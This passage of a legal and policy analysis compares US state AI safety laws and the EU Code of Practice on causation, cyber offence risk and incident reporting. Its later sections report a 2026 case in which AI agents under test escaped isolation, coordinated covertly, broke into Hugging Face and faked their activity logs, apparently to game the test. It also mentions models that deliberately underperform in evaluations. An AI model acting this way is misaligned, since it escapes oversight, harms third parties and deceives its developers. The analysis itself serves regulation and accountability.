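The lower standard seems the better reading, since lawmakers put the idea of marginal risk into a specific exclusion and used a broader word for everything else. A developer could argue that the exclusion for combined software is largely unnecessary too, so redundancy proves little. It could also cite the advice of California's expert group to focus on marginal risk, which is close to a but-for test.

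### An attack that succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%

Suppose a criminal group attacks hospital software. Its own staff succeed in 40% of their attacks. When the group hands the work to a model and leaves it unsupervised, 60% succeed. Out of 100 attacks with the model, 60 succeed, of which 40 would have succeeded anyway and 20 would not. The share of successful attacks attributable to the model is:

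(0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 1/3

Any one successful attack would therefore have had about a 33% chance of failing without the model. That is below 50%, so the model does not meet a but-for test with a more-likely-than-not standard. It may still have made a material contribution, because it carried out the break-in, which is not a trivial part of the attack.

The but-for test is met only if the model more than doubles the attackers' success rate. If a group succeeds 40% of the time without the model, it would have to succeed more than 80% of the time with it. If the group already succeeds more than half the time, the test could not be met even if the model raised its success rate to 100%. On these figures alone, the test would be most lenient towards a developer whose model helped the most capable criminals.

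One third is the minimum share because the calculation assumes that the model never spoils an attack that the staff would have completed without it. If it sometimes does, more of the successes with the model are attacks that the staff would have failed to complete alone. In the extreme case, the 40 attacks that would have worked without the model all fail with it, and all 60 successes depend on the model.

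The number of attacks can matter more than the success rate. If the model's speed lets the group attempt 30 attacks a year instead of 10, successful attacks rise from 4 to 18. The model then accounts for 14 of the 18, or 78%, and its contribution easily passes the but-for test. A developer that compares only success rates would miss the effect of the extra attempts.

British courts distinguish between contributing to a harm and increasing its risk. In *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight. The cause may have been too much oxygen from his doctors or one of several other conditions, and the House of Lords refused to assume that the oxygen had contributed. A model is in a similar position if it gave the group a plan that the group may never have used. But if the logs show that the model found the flaw and broke in, its contribution is established,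 as the grinder dust's was in *Bonnington*.

The choice of test changes how much risk a developer should count in an assessment before release. Suppose that any successful attack would cost more than $1 billion, and that an attack has a 60% chance of succeeding with the model's help, 20 percentage points more than without it. The developer should count the full 60% under the lower standard, but only the extra 20 points under the but-for test.

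The same choice arises over the amount of damage. If an attack would have caused $700 million in damage without the model but causes $1.3 billion with it, the model added $600 million. This attack could qualify because the definition requires the model to contribute materially to more than $1 billion in total damage, not to add $1 billion itself.

Competing models create the hardest problem for the but-for test. If five companies offer models that are equally good at hacking, an attacker who could not use one would use another. Each company could argue that its model made no difference, and if that argument succeeded, no model would count as posing a catastrophic risk. Courts are generally reluctant to excuse someone who caused damage because someone else would have done the same. The public-information exclusion also supports rejecting the argument, since a developer cannot rely on another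 foundation model as the alternative source.

### Disclosure laws and liability laws

Causation matters differently in a law that requires disclosure than in one that makes a company pay for harm. SB 1047 would have done both. It would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models and required developers to take reasonable care. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

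SB 53 has no penalty for contributing to a disaster. A developer whose model materially contributes to a $2 billion attack owes nothing under the act if it published the required documents, followed its framework and reported the incident. Hiding a risk, however, can bring a $1 million penalty even if no attack happens. A broad reading of "materially contribute" therefore burdens developers much less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047. Its main effect is to give them more to assess, publish and report.

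The acts give victims no new claim, so victims have to rely on ordinary law, but the acts could still affect a lawsuit. In California, a court may presume that someone was careless if they broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. A hospital could argue that a developer broke SB 53 by ignoring its own framework and that this caused the attack's damage. The developer would answer that SB 53 is meant to inform the public rather than prevent attacks. The hospital could then cite the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", which the New York State Senate's text of the rewritten RAISE Act repeats.

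California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law) also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This matters for unsupervised cyberattacks, because the model carries them out alone. The developer may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so it could use the 40% and 60% figures in the example to argue that the attack would probably have happened anyway.

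### Blaming another person or factor

The RAISE Act's clause on blaming "another person, entity, or factor" was already in the first version, in almost the same words, before the 2026 rewrite. The clause lets a developer argue that one of these was to blame but does not guarantee that the argument will succeed.

The clause would help very little in a penalty case, because a developer that failed to publish its framework cannot excuse the failure by blaming a hacker. It could matter more in a dispute over whether the developer had to report an attack. The developer might blame the criminal who started the model, the hospital that ignored a security update or the company that wrote the flawed software. Even if all three shared responsibility, the model's contribution could still be material, because several causes can each contribute materially to the same harm.

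SB 53 has no equivalent clause. But California lets defendants in lawsuits over harm from AI introduce evidence of other people's fault, according to AGORA's summary of the law on autonomous AI. In both states, shared fault may reduce what a developer owes for pain and suffering, but each defendant can generally be liable for all of a victim's economic losses. Attackers are often abroad or unknown, so a developer found only partly at fault could end up paying most of the damages.

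### Bills that would grant immunity above the threshold

An Illinois bill, SB 3444 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), used similar figures to protect developers from lawsuits. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and to have followed the protocol before release. A developer that already had a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the EU's requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models.

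Because negligence is neither intentional nor reckless, the bill would have protected careless developers from liability for the largest disasters but not for smaller ones. If a careless developer's model caused $900 million of damage, victims could have sued for all of it, but if it caused $1.1 billion, they could have recovered nothing.

Apart from weapons of mass destruction, SB 3444 covered only harm from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". A court's finding that a criminal supervised the attack would therefore have removed the developer's immunity, whereas the same finding benefits a developer under SB 53. To claim immunity under SB 3444, a developer would also have had to accept that its own model had at least materially enabled the harm.

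OpenAI at first supported the bill, according to a *WIRED* report that Miller (2026) relayed in April in *It's just a bill*, a column on Illinois politics. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass because its protections were so weak. By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer said "we do not support the liability safe harbor", as Miller reported in a later column. The bill missed several committee deadlines, and on 22 May 2026 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the state instead enacted SB 315, its disclosure and audit law.

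| Law or bill | Harm figures | Causal wording | Effect on developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | mass casualties or at least $500 million | caused or materially enabled | limits on release; penalties and damages | vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | caused or materially enabled, with a rule for human actors | limits on release; penalties | rewritten in 2026 |
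| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | materially contribute | disclosure and reporting | enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | caused or materially enabled | immunity unless intentional or reckless | back in committee, May 2026 |

Other Illinois bills did not tie liability to catastrophic harm. SB 3261 would have made developers liable for certain injuries to children and used a catastrophic-risk threshold of 50 people only for incident reports, according to Fortune. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would apply product liability to AI systems with defective designs or inadequate warnings, and its synopsis includes no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

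Two bills in Congress address AI developers' liability without using casualty or damage thresholds. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their models, if the developers publish certain technical information. Three months later, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI products in federal court. Neither bill appears to have become law.

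## The EU Code's cyber offence risk, which has no numbers

The EU's Code of Practice covers much of the misuse that the state laws leave out. It defines cyber offence risk by how much a model helps attackers, so a developer does not have to forecast 51 casualties or $1 billion of damage, or show that the model would act alone.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". The definition covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact that an offensive operation could have. A model might do either by finding software flaws automatically, writing code that exploits them, helping to run a live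 operation or multiplying the number of attacks.

A model can enable an attack by writing malware or planning a break-in that people then carry out. The human decisions in the GTG-1002 spying campaign therefore make no difference under the Code, although they probably keep the campaign outside the state clause.

Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of risk, includes a model's ability to evade human oversight and the level of oversight under which it works. A developer therefore weighs oversight along with other factors. Oversight may lower the risk when the developer's own staff provide it, but may raise the risk when a criminal is correcting the model's mistakes.

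Lower barriers to entry let people who previously lacked the skill carry out attacks, while greater impact concerns attackers who were already capable, such as a gang that uses a model to attack more often. Both effects count even if no single attack is very damaging, because the Code doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

"Large-scale sophisticated" is harder to interpret. Read literally, the phrase requires an attack to be both, which could exclude a crude worm that spreads through software used by thousands of hospitals. Under the Code's recitals, signatories are to resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm, which favours including the worm. The Code also does not specify whether "large-scale" refers to the number of victims, the amount of damage or the importance of the target.

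The word "including" makes critical systems only an example. A carmaker's factories might not count as critical infrastructure, but the attack on Jaguar Land Rover affected more than 5,000 organizations and would probably count as large-scale. A developer has to estimate how severe the harm would be, and the Code doesn't limit that harm to property, so no one would need to decide whether the carmaker's lost income was property damage.

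The table compares the two definitions. It assumes that the developer could foresee each attack and that its model made a real contribution.

| Situation | State definition of catastrophic risk | EU cyber offence risk |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal directs a model through a sophisticated attack that destroys $2 billion of property | probably excluded, because a person oversaw the attack | covered |
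| An unsupervised model spreads a crude worm that destroys $1.2 billion of property | covered, if it is one incident | uncertain, because the attack is not sophisticated |
| A model helps novices carry out 1,000 unrelated attacks costing $5 million each | excluded, because no single incident is large enough | probably covered |
| A model helps spies copy data from 30 organizations, with little property loss | excluded | probably covered |

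### Significant compared with what?

The definition does not specify the baseline for judging whether a model "significantly" lowers barriers. If the comparison is with attackers who have no AI, many models that can program well might qualify. If it is with attackers who already use the best models on the market, a new model would add risk only if it were better than its competitors.

Other parts of the Code suggest that a competitor's model is not an automatic excuse. Commitment 6, on protecting models from theft, exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The cyber definition has no such comparison with publicly available models, which suggests the drafters did not want one there. Appendix 2 lets a developer do less testing if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The developer must know the reference model's design and safeguards well and have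 no good reason to think its risks unacceptable, so a competitor's poorly protected model would rarely qualify.

A developer still has to consider what attackers can already do. Measure 3.1 lists market analyses of other models' capabilities as a way to gather information, and Appendix 1.3 includes the balance between attackers and defenders. A similar model elsewhere can therefore affect the risk estimate but does not determine it.

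### From the definition to a decision

A signatory must complete a full assessment before releasing a model that programs much better than its last one.

Under Measure 2.1, the developer first identifies the systemic risks. For most risks, it makes a list and then analyses each one's nature and sources. Appendix 1.2 sets out the relevant characteristics, such as whether harm could spread faster than anyone could respond, set off other harms or be hard to reverse. Cyber offence doesn't need this analysis because it is one of the four risks that every signatory must include. The developer can conclude that its model poses little cyber risk only after assessing that risk.

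If the crude hospital worm is not sophisticated enough to meet the cyber definition, the developer may still have to include it under the open-ended route, as a risk to critical infrastructure or public health.

The developer then writes scenarios under Measure 2.2. One might describe a criminal gang using the model against software that hospitals share, and another a foreign intelligence service using it against a power grid. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate". The later tests have to fit the scenarios, so if one involves a state-backed group, the testers must try to get as much out of the model as that group could.

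Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. Suitable methods include attack exercises and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. Testers must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than a safe reference model or the developer searched early but found no one qualified.

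Test results show what a model can do but not how much harm would follow. Risk modelling under Measure 3.3 is meant to estimate that harm by connecting the scenarios to the evidence. For the hospital scenario, a developer might consider how many gangs would try such an attack, how often they would get past the model's safeguards, how many hospitals use the software and how long repairs would take.

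Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a single word such as "critical", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. One developer might report a 1% to 3% yearly chance of an attack costing €500 million to €2 billion, which implies an expected loss of €5 million to €60 million a year. Another developer with the same evidence could write "unlikely, high impact". Samwald and colleagues treat both formats as acceptable. A range that passes €1 billion has no automatic consequence.

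### Tiers, margin and release

The developer then compares the risk with the measurable, capability-based tiers in its safety framework. Measure 4.1 also lets it build risk estimates into these tiers. For cyber offence, the first tier might cover models that can help a beginner repair existing attack code. The second might cover models that can break into a small, poorly defended company network without help, and the third might cover models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended network.

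At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so that the developer doesn't run out of tiers as its models improve. If the new model reaches the third tier in this example, the developer has to define a fourth. In the framework, the developer must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a framework text hosted by the AI testing organization METR, follows this structure, with capability-based tiers for each of the four risks and safeguards for each tier.

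The developer also has to add a safety margin, for which the Code gives no figure. The margin has to allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and users who get around the safeguards. If a tier begins when a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, a cautious developer might apply that tier's safeguards at 40%, while a less cautious one might wait until 48% and would have to justify the smaller margin.

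Under Measure 4.2, a developer whose model reaches a tier can still release it after adding safeguards and assessing it again, if the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards might include limiting access to vetted users. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos to selected partners as a measure of this kind. If the risk remains unacceptable, the developer has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. The rule also covers continued development and internal use, so a company cannot postpone the decision until it wants to sell the model.

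Like California's law, the Code lets the company set its own thresholds, but it requires a signatory to defend them in more detail. The signatory must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. For each model, it must also give the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The Code does not give a formula for estimating expected harm from a model's hacking ability.

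### How the wording developed

The AI Act's preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities, including discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the Code's first draft, in November 2024, did little more than repeat those terms. The final text, from July 2025, describes what those capabilities would let attackers do. This narrowed the definition to large-scale sophisticated attacks, but it also made clear that help for unskilled attackers counts.

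The drafters also dropped key performance indicators (KPIs), which the AI Act allows a code of practice to include to measure whether companies are meeting their commitments. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in March, contained none, and the drafters wrote in its introduction that readers should not expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead. KPIs would have measured compliance rather than harm, so dropping them did not remove a limit on deaths or damage.

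Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered a numeric limit on harm in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), before drafting of the Code began. In their example, a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They thought risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they address harm directly, but considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

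Anderljung later became one of the Code's vice-chairs, and the Code has a similar structure. Capabilities define the tiers, and estimates of harm can support them. The similarity does not prove that the paper shaped the Code, but the paper's concern about unreliable estimates is the best available explanation for why the Code has no equivalent of the $1 billion threshold. The paper also recommended that companies state their limits on acceptable risk as numbers, which the Code leaves optional. Koessler and her co-authors thought regulators would ultimately be the most legitimate bodies to set such limits.

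### What the AI Office has added since

In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce to help signatories apply the Code consistently. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Many signatories make models too small for the safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

The taskforce came closest to addressing what a model should be compared with on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company release a riskier model than its framework would otherwise allow because competitors have already released comparable ones. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reported that the AI Office accepts such clauses only in exceptional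 circumstances and under strict evidentiary and procedural requirements. A developer therefore cannot justify a release simply by pointing to a rival's equally good hacking model. The AI Office's position limits exceptions to a company's risk tiers but does not settle where those tiers should be.

At the same meeting, the AI Office explained how data on a model's actual use can inform the risk assessment. This could help with cyber offence, because developers cannot learn from pre-release tests how many criminals will try to use a model. If a developer finds that novices are completing break-ins with the model's help, it has direct evidence of lower barriers to entry and may have to revise its estimate.

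The European Commission's AI Office report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers how companies should divide responsibility for managing risk, and interprets the Code through its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. The same approach would help interpret "large-scale sophisticated", and an emphasis on purpose would again favour including a crude but devastating attack.

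The EU is also building its own capacity to test models. Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* says the deadlines in the Commission's plan, published on 7 July 2026, include a secure platform for testing AI with advanced cyber capabilities by the end of 2026 and an EU capacity to evaluate models, including for cybersecurity, in 2027. Regulators could then check a developer's results instead of relying on its report. The Commission does not appear to have published a common cyber tier for all developers, so each developer still uses its own.

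### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, which is several hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation under the state laws.

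Those fines are for breaking the AI Act, not the Code. If a signatory releases a model above its own cyber tier without the promised safeguards, the Commission must still show that the company failed in its legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The broken promise would be strong evidence of that. In California, by contrast, failing to follow a published framework is itself a violation. Following the Code does not fully protect a signatory either, because under the Code's stated objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

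The Commission's first publicly known questions about cyber incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked real organizations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These were requests for information, and the Commission did not accuse either company of breaking the law.

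The incidents also show how the Code's risks can overlap. If a model attacks a company during a test without anyone asking it to, the incident is relevant to the risk of loss of control, another of the four risks that signatories must assess. It is also evidence of the model's hacking skill, so the developer should consider it under cyber offence as well.

### Providers that have not signed

Meta and other non-signatories do not have to adopt the Code's tiers or its definition of cyber offence. The AI Act still requires any provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The Act's preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities, so it is hard to argue that this duty leaves out hacking. A preamble is not binding by itself, but EU courts use it to interpret the articles.

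A non-signatory also has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. In practice, the Commission is therefore likely to judge them against the Code. A non-signatory could propose a numeric limit on expected damage instead of capability tiers, but it would have to persuade the Commission that its damage estimates were reliable enough.

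xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so its commitments on cyber offence are the same as those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Flexibility and vagueness

The strength of the EU approach is that a developer may have to act before anyone can forecast a disaster. Suppose tests show that a model lets beginners break into small company networks, but nobody can say whether this will cause a billion-dollar attack. A developer subject only to the state laws could reasonably conclude that it had found no catastrophic risk, but a signatory of the Code would have to compare the result with its risk tiers and might have to restrict access before release.

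Without fixed numbers, the rules are also easier to keep current. A hacking test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may be too easy next year, and developers can change their tiers without waiting for a legislature. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs also recommended reviewing the Code's text at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office.

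The same freedom can lead to different safeguards for equally dangerous models. Two companies might have models with identical hacking skills. The first company requires strict safeguards once a model can break into a small company network, while the second requires them only once a model can find unknown flaws in a well-defended network. If both models can do the first task but not the second, only the first company has to add the safeguards. Both tiers are measurable, and each company has a tier that its model has not reached.

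The AI Office could reject the second company's tier as inappropriate, but the Code's standard for "appropriate" is uncertain. The glossary defines the word partly in terms of best practice, which it defines as what providers of these models accept as best. If most companies choose lenient cyber tiers, each can cite the others' tiers as best practice. But the glossary also requires a measure to be suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so the AI Office could object to lenient tiers even if they were the industry norm. It would need its own technical evidence to do so convincingly.

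Such evidence requires specialists. The chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and warned that nobody there had the job of tracking developments at the frontier of AI. In an open letter that Uuk summarized in November 2026, three civil society groups and their co-signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

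Replacing the definition with the American figures would not solve these problems. A developer would still have to guess whether its model could cause $1 billion of damage, and two companies could disagree about that as easily as about tiers. Switching to the figures would also mean losing the earlier action that capability tiers allow.

A common minimum tier for cyber offence would be a better remedy. The AI Office could specify a set of attack exercises, the help and computing power that testers must give the model, and a score at which every developer has to apply strong safeguards. Companies could still set stricter tiers. The AI Office would have to replace the exercises as models improved and keep some secret so that developers could not train for them. The Code already requires measurable tiers, so this would add a number for what a model can do without requiring one for deaths or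 damage.

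## When an actual cyberattack must be reported

Separate rules determine whether, and how quickly, a developer must report an actual attack to a government. California and New York mostly require a report only if somebody is hurt or the harm is catastrophic. The EU's Code of Practice also covers a serious cybersecurity breach that injures nobody. The two approaches lead to different results for the July 2026 attack in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

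### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act has the same list:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
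2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first and third kinds require at least one injury, which can be minor. If a model escapes its developer's control and makes a factory robot break a worker's arm, the developer must report it. If the same model destroys $900 million of data but hurts nobody, the developer probably does not have to report it, because property damage counts only under the second kind.

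The second kind has no harm threshold of its own, but it is more naturally read as covering only incidents that pass one of the two harm thresholds, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of passing one of them. An attorney general could still argue that it covers smaller losses. If a developer foresees an attack costing more than $1 billion, and the attack happens but costs $300 million, part of the foreseen harm has occurred.

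The first kind leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under this heading until someone was hurt. By then the thieves might have used the model for months, and the company might be unable to connect an injury to the stolen copy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that lawmakers had limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Only reports of the fourth kind can warn the state before any harm occurs.

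### 15 days, 72 hours or 24 hours

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, it will have 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer learns on a Monday that its model falsified activity logs, and its lawyers then take six weeks to decide whether this shows an increased catastrophic risk. In New York the 72 hours would probably start on that Monday, if the facts already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California the developer could argue that it discovered a "critical safety incident" only when the lawyers finished. A court might reject that argument, but SB 53 has no "reasonable belief" wording that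 would rule it out.

Both states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If a model has escaped control and is shutting down a hospital's equipment, but no patient has been harmed yet, the event is not an incident of the third kind. The 24-hour duty might then begin only with the first injury, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth kind describes.

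The report can be short. California's form must cover the date of the event, why it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, so a hacked company can file one without waiting for the developer. Both states exempt developers' reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

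SB 53's good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not missed reports, so a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident because of an honest misjudgment can still face a penalty.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an internal-only research prototype. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told California legislators that the company had run the tests with reduced safeguards, leaving out the filters that would normally stop a model from pursuing high-risk hacking. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they passed information to one another through software in the test environment and exploited a flaw to reach the internet.

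OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

METR investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents had found the improvised message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI said the agents wanted secret information that would help them cheat on the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to work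 out how the test was scored.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Lindsay said the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

Less is publicly known about what OpenAI knew before the attack. The outside investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. These limits make it harder to say when any reporting deadline would have started.

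### "Did not meet the threshold"

Two California Assembly committees discussed the attack at a joint hearing on 10 August. The hearing is listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) is a machine-generated transcript of it.

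Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's new reporting portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He did not specify which threshold. Bauer-Kahan then listed computing power, spending, 50 casualties and $1 billion. Neither mentioned the two kinds of incident that require only one injury, or the kind that involves deception.

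Snow's answer also referred to Bauer-Kahan's remark that when the law passed, no company had met its thresholds. That remark may have concerned which companies and models the law covers rather than which incidents they must report, so the transcript doesn't show that the office had compared the attack with each of the four kinds of incident. Snow made clear that the state had learned of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure. Lindsay declined to classify the attack legally while OpenAI's investigation was under way.

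The hearing was 16 days before METR published its report, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is correct, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the law.

One possible explanation is that none of the models involved was trained with more than 10^26 operations, in which case none was a frontier model and no report was due. OpenAI does not usually publish the number of operations used in training. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one model in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about non-frontier models. The analysis below assumes that at least one of the deceptive OpenAI models was above the threshold.

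### Applying the four kinds to the attack

Three of the four kinds are easy to rule out on the public facts:

- **Weights:** No public account describes an injury, so the first kind would not apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights.
- **Catastrophic harm:** The attack was the right type of conduct, because no human directed it, but nothing suggests more than 50 casualties or losses near $1 billion.
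- **Loss of control:** OpenAI arguably lost control of hundreds of agents. Lindsay said the answer depends partly on whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether people could contain it. The question makes no difference here because nobody was hurt.

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that a loss of control would have to foreseeably lead to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The act's threshold for this kind of incident is much lower, a single bodily injury, but the attack did not meet that either.

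The fourth kind comes much closer to fitting. Faking an activity log is a deceptive technique, and if OpenAI relied on those logs to watch its agents, the deception was aimed at its monitoring. The hidden message board is weaker evidence, since using an unauthorized channel is not always an attempt to mislead. Even if the agents faked the logs only to improve their test results, as OpenAI could argue, hiding a forbidden method from the people running the test would still undermine their monitoring.

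The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed these tests to measure hacking skill. The exception would cover a test of whether a model will disable its own monitoring when tempted, but not a test of whether it can break into a practice server. Mission Local described SB 53's reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, but the act's exception is narrower than that. If it covered every evaluation, developers would not have to report deception found during evaluations, where they are most likely to discover it.

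OpenAI's best defence is that the deception did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The prototype was unreleased and had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI deactivated it afterwards. A break-in that causes modest damage does not prove that a billion-dollar attack is likely.

Catastrophic risk under SB 53 can come from developing a model or using it internally, so it does not depend on a release. Deactivating the prototype reduced the later risk but did not change what the agents had already shown they could do. The act also requires that the risk increase, not that a disaster be likely. If a developer had put the yearly chance of an unsupervised attack causing a billion dollars in damage at 0.2%, and raised it to 1% after seeing hundreds of agents cooperate in a real break-in and falsify their records, most people would call that a material increase.

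OpenAI therefore plausibly had a duty to report, and the case for one is stronger than Snow's short answer suggests. The duty is uncertain because the act does not specify how large an increase must be or what to compare it with. If the 15 days began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, they ended on 4 August, six days before the hearing. If OpenAI found the faked logs after that date in July, the deadline was later. OpenAI's public announcement in July would not have replaced a report to the state.

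Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local. Senator Scott Wiener told the site that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. His argument is reasonable, because the bill's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. But those events counted only if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same defence.

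### The EU deadlines

Measure 9.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets four deadlines for a developer's first report to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. Each deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | no |
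| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days | probably yes |
| Death of a person | 10 days | no |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | unclear |

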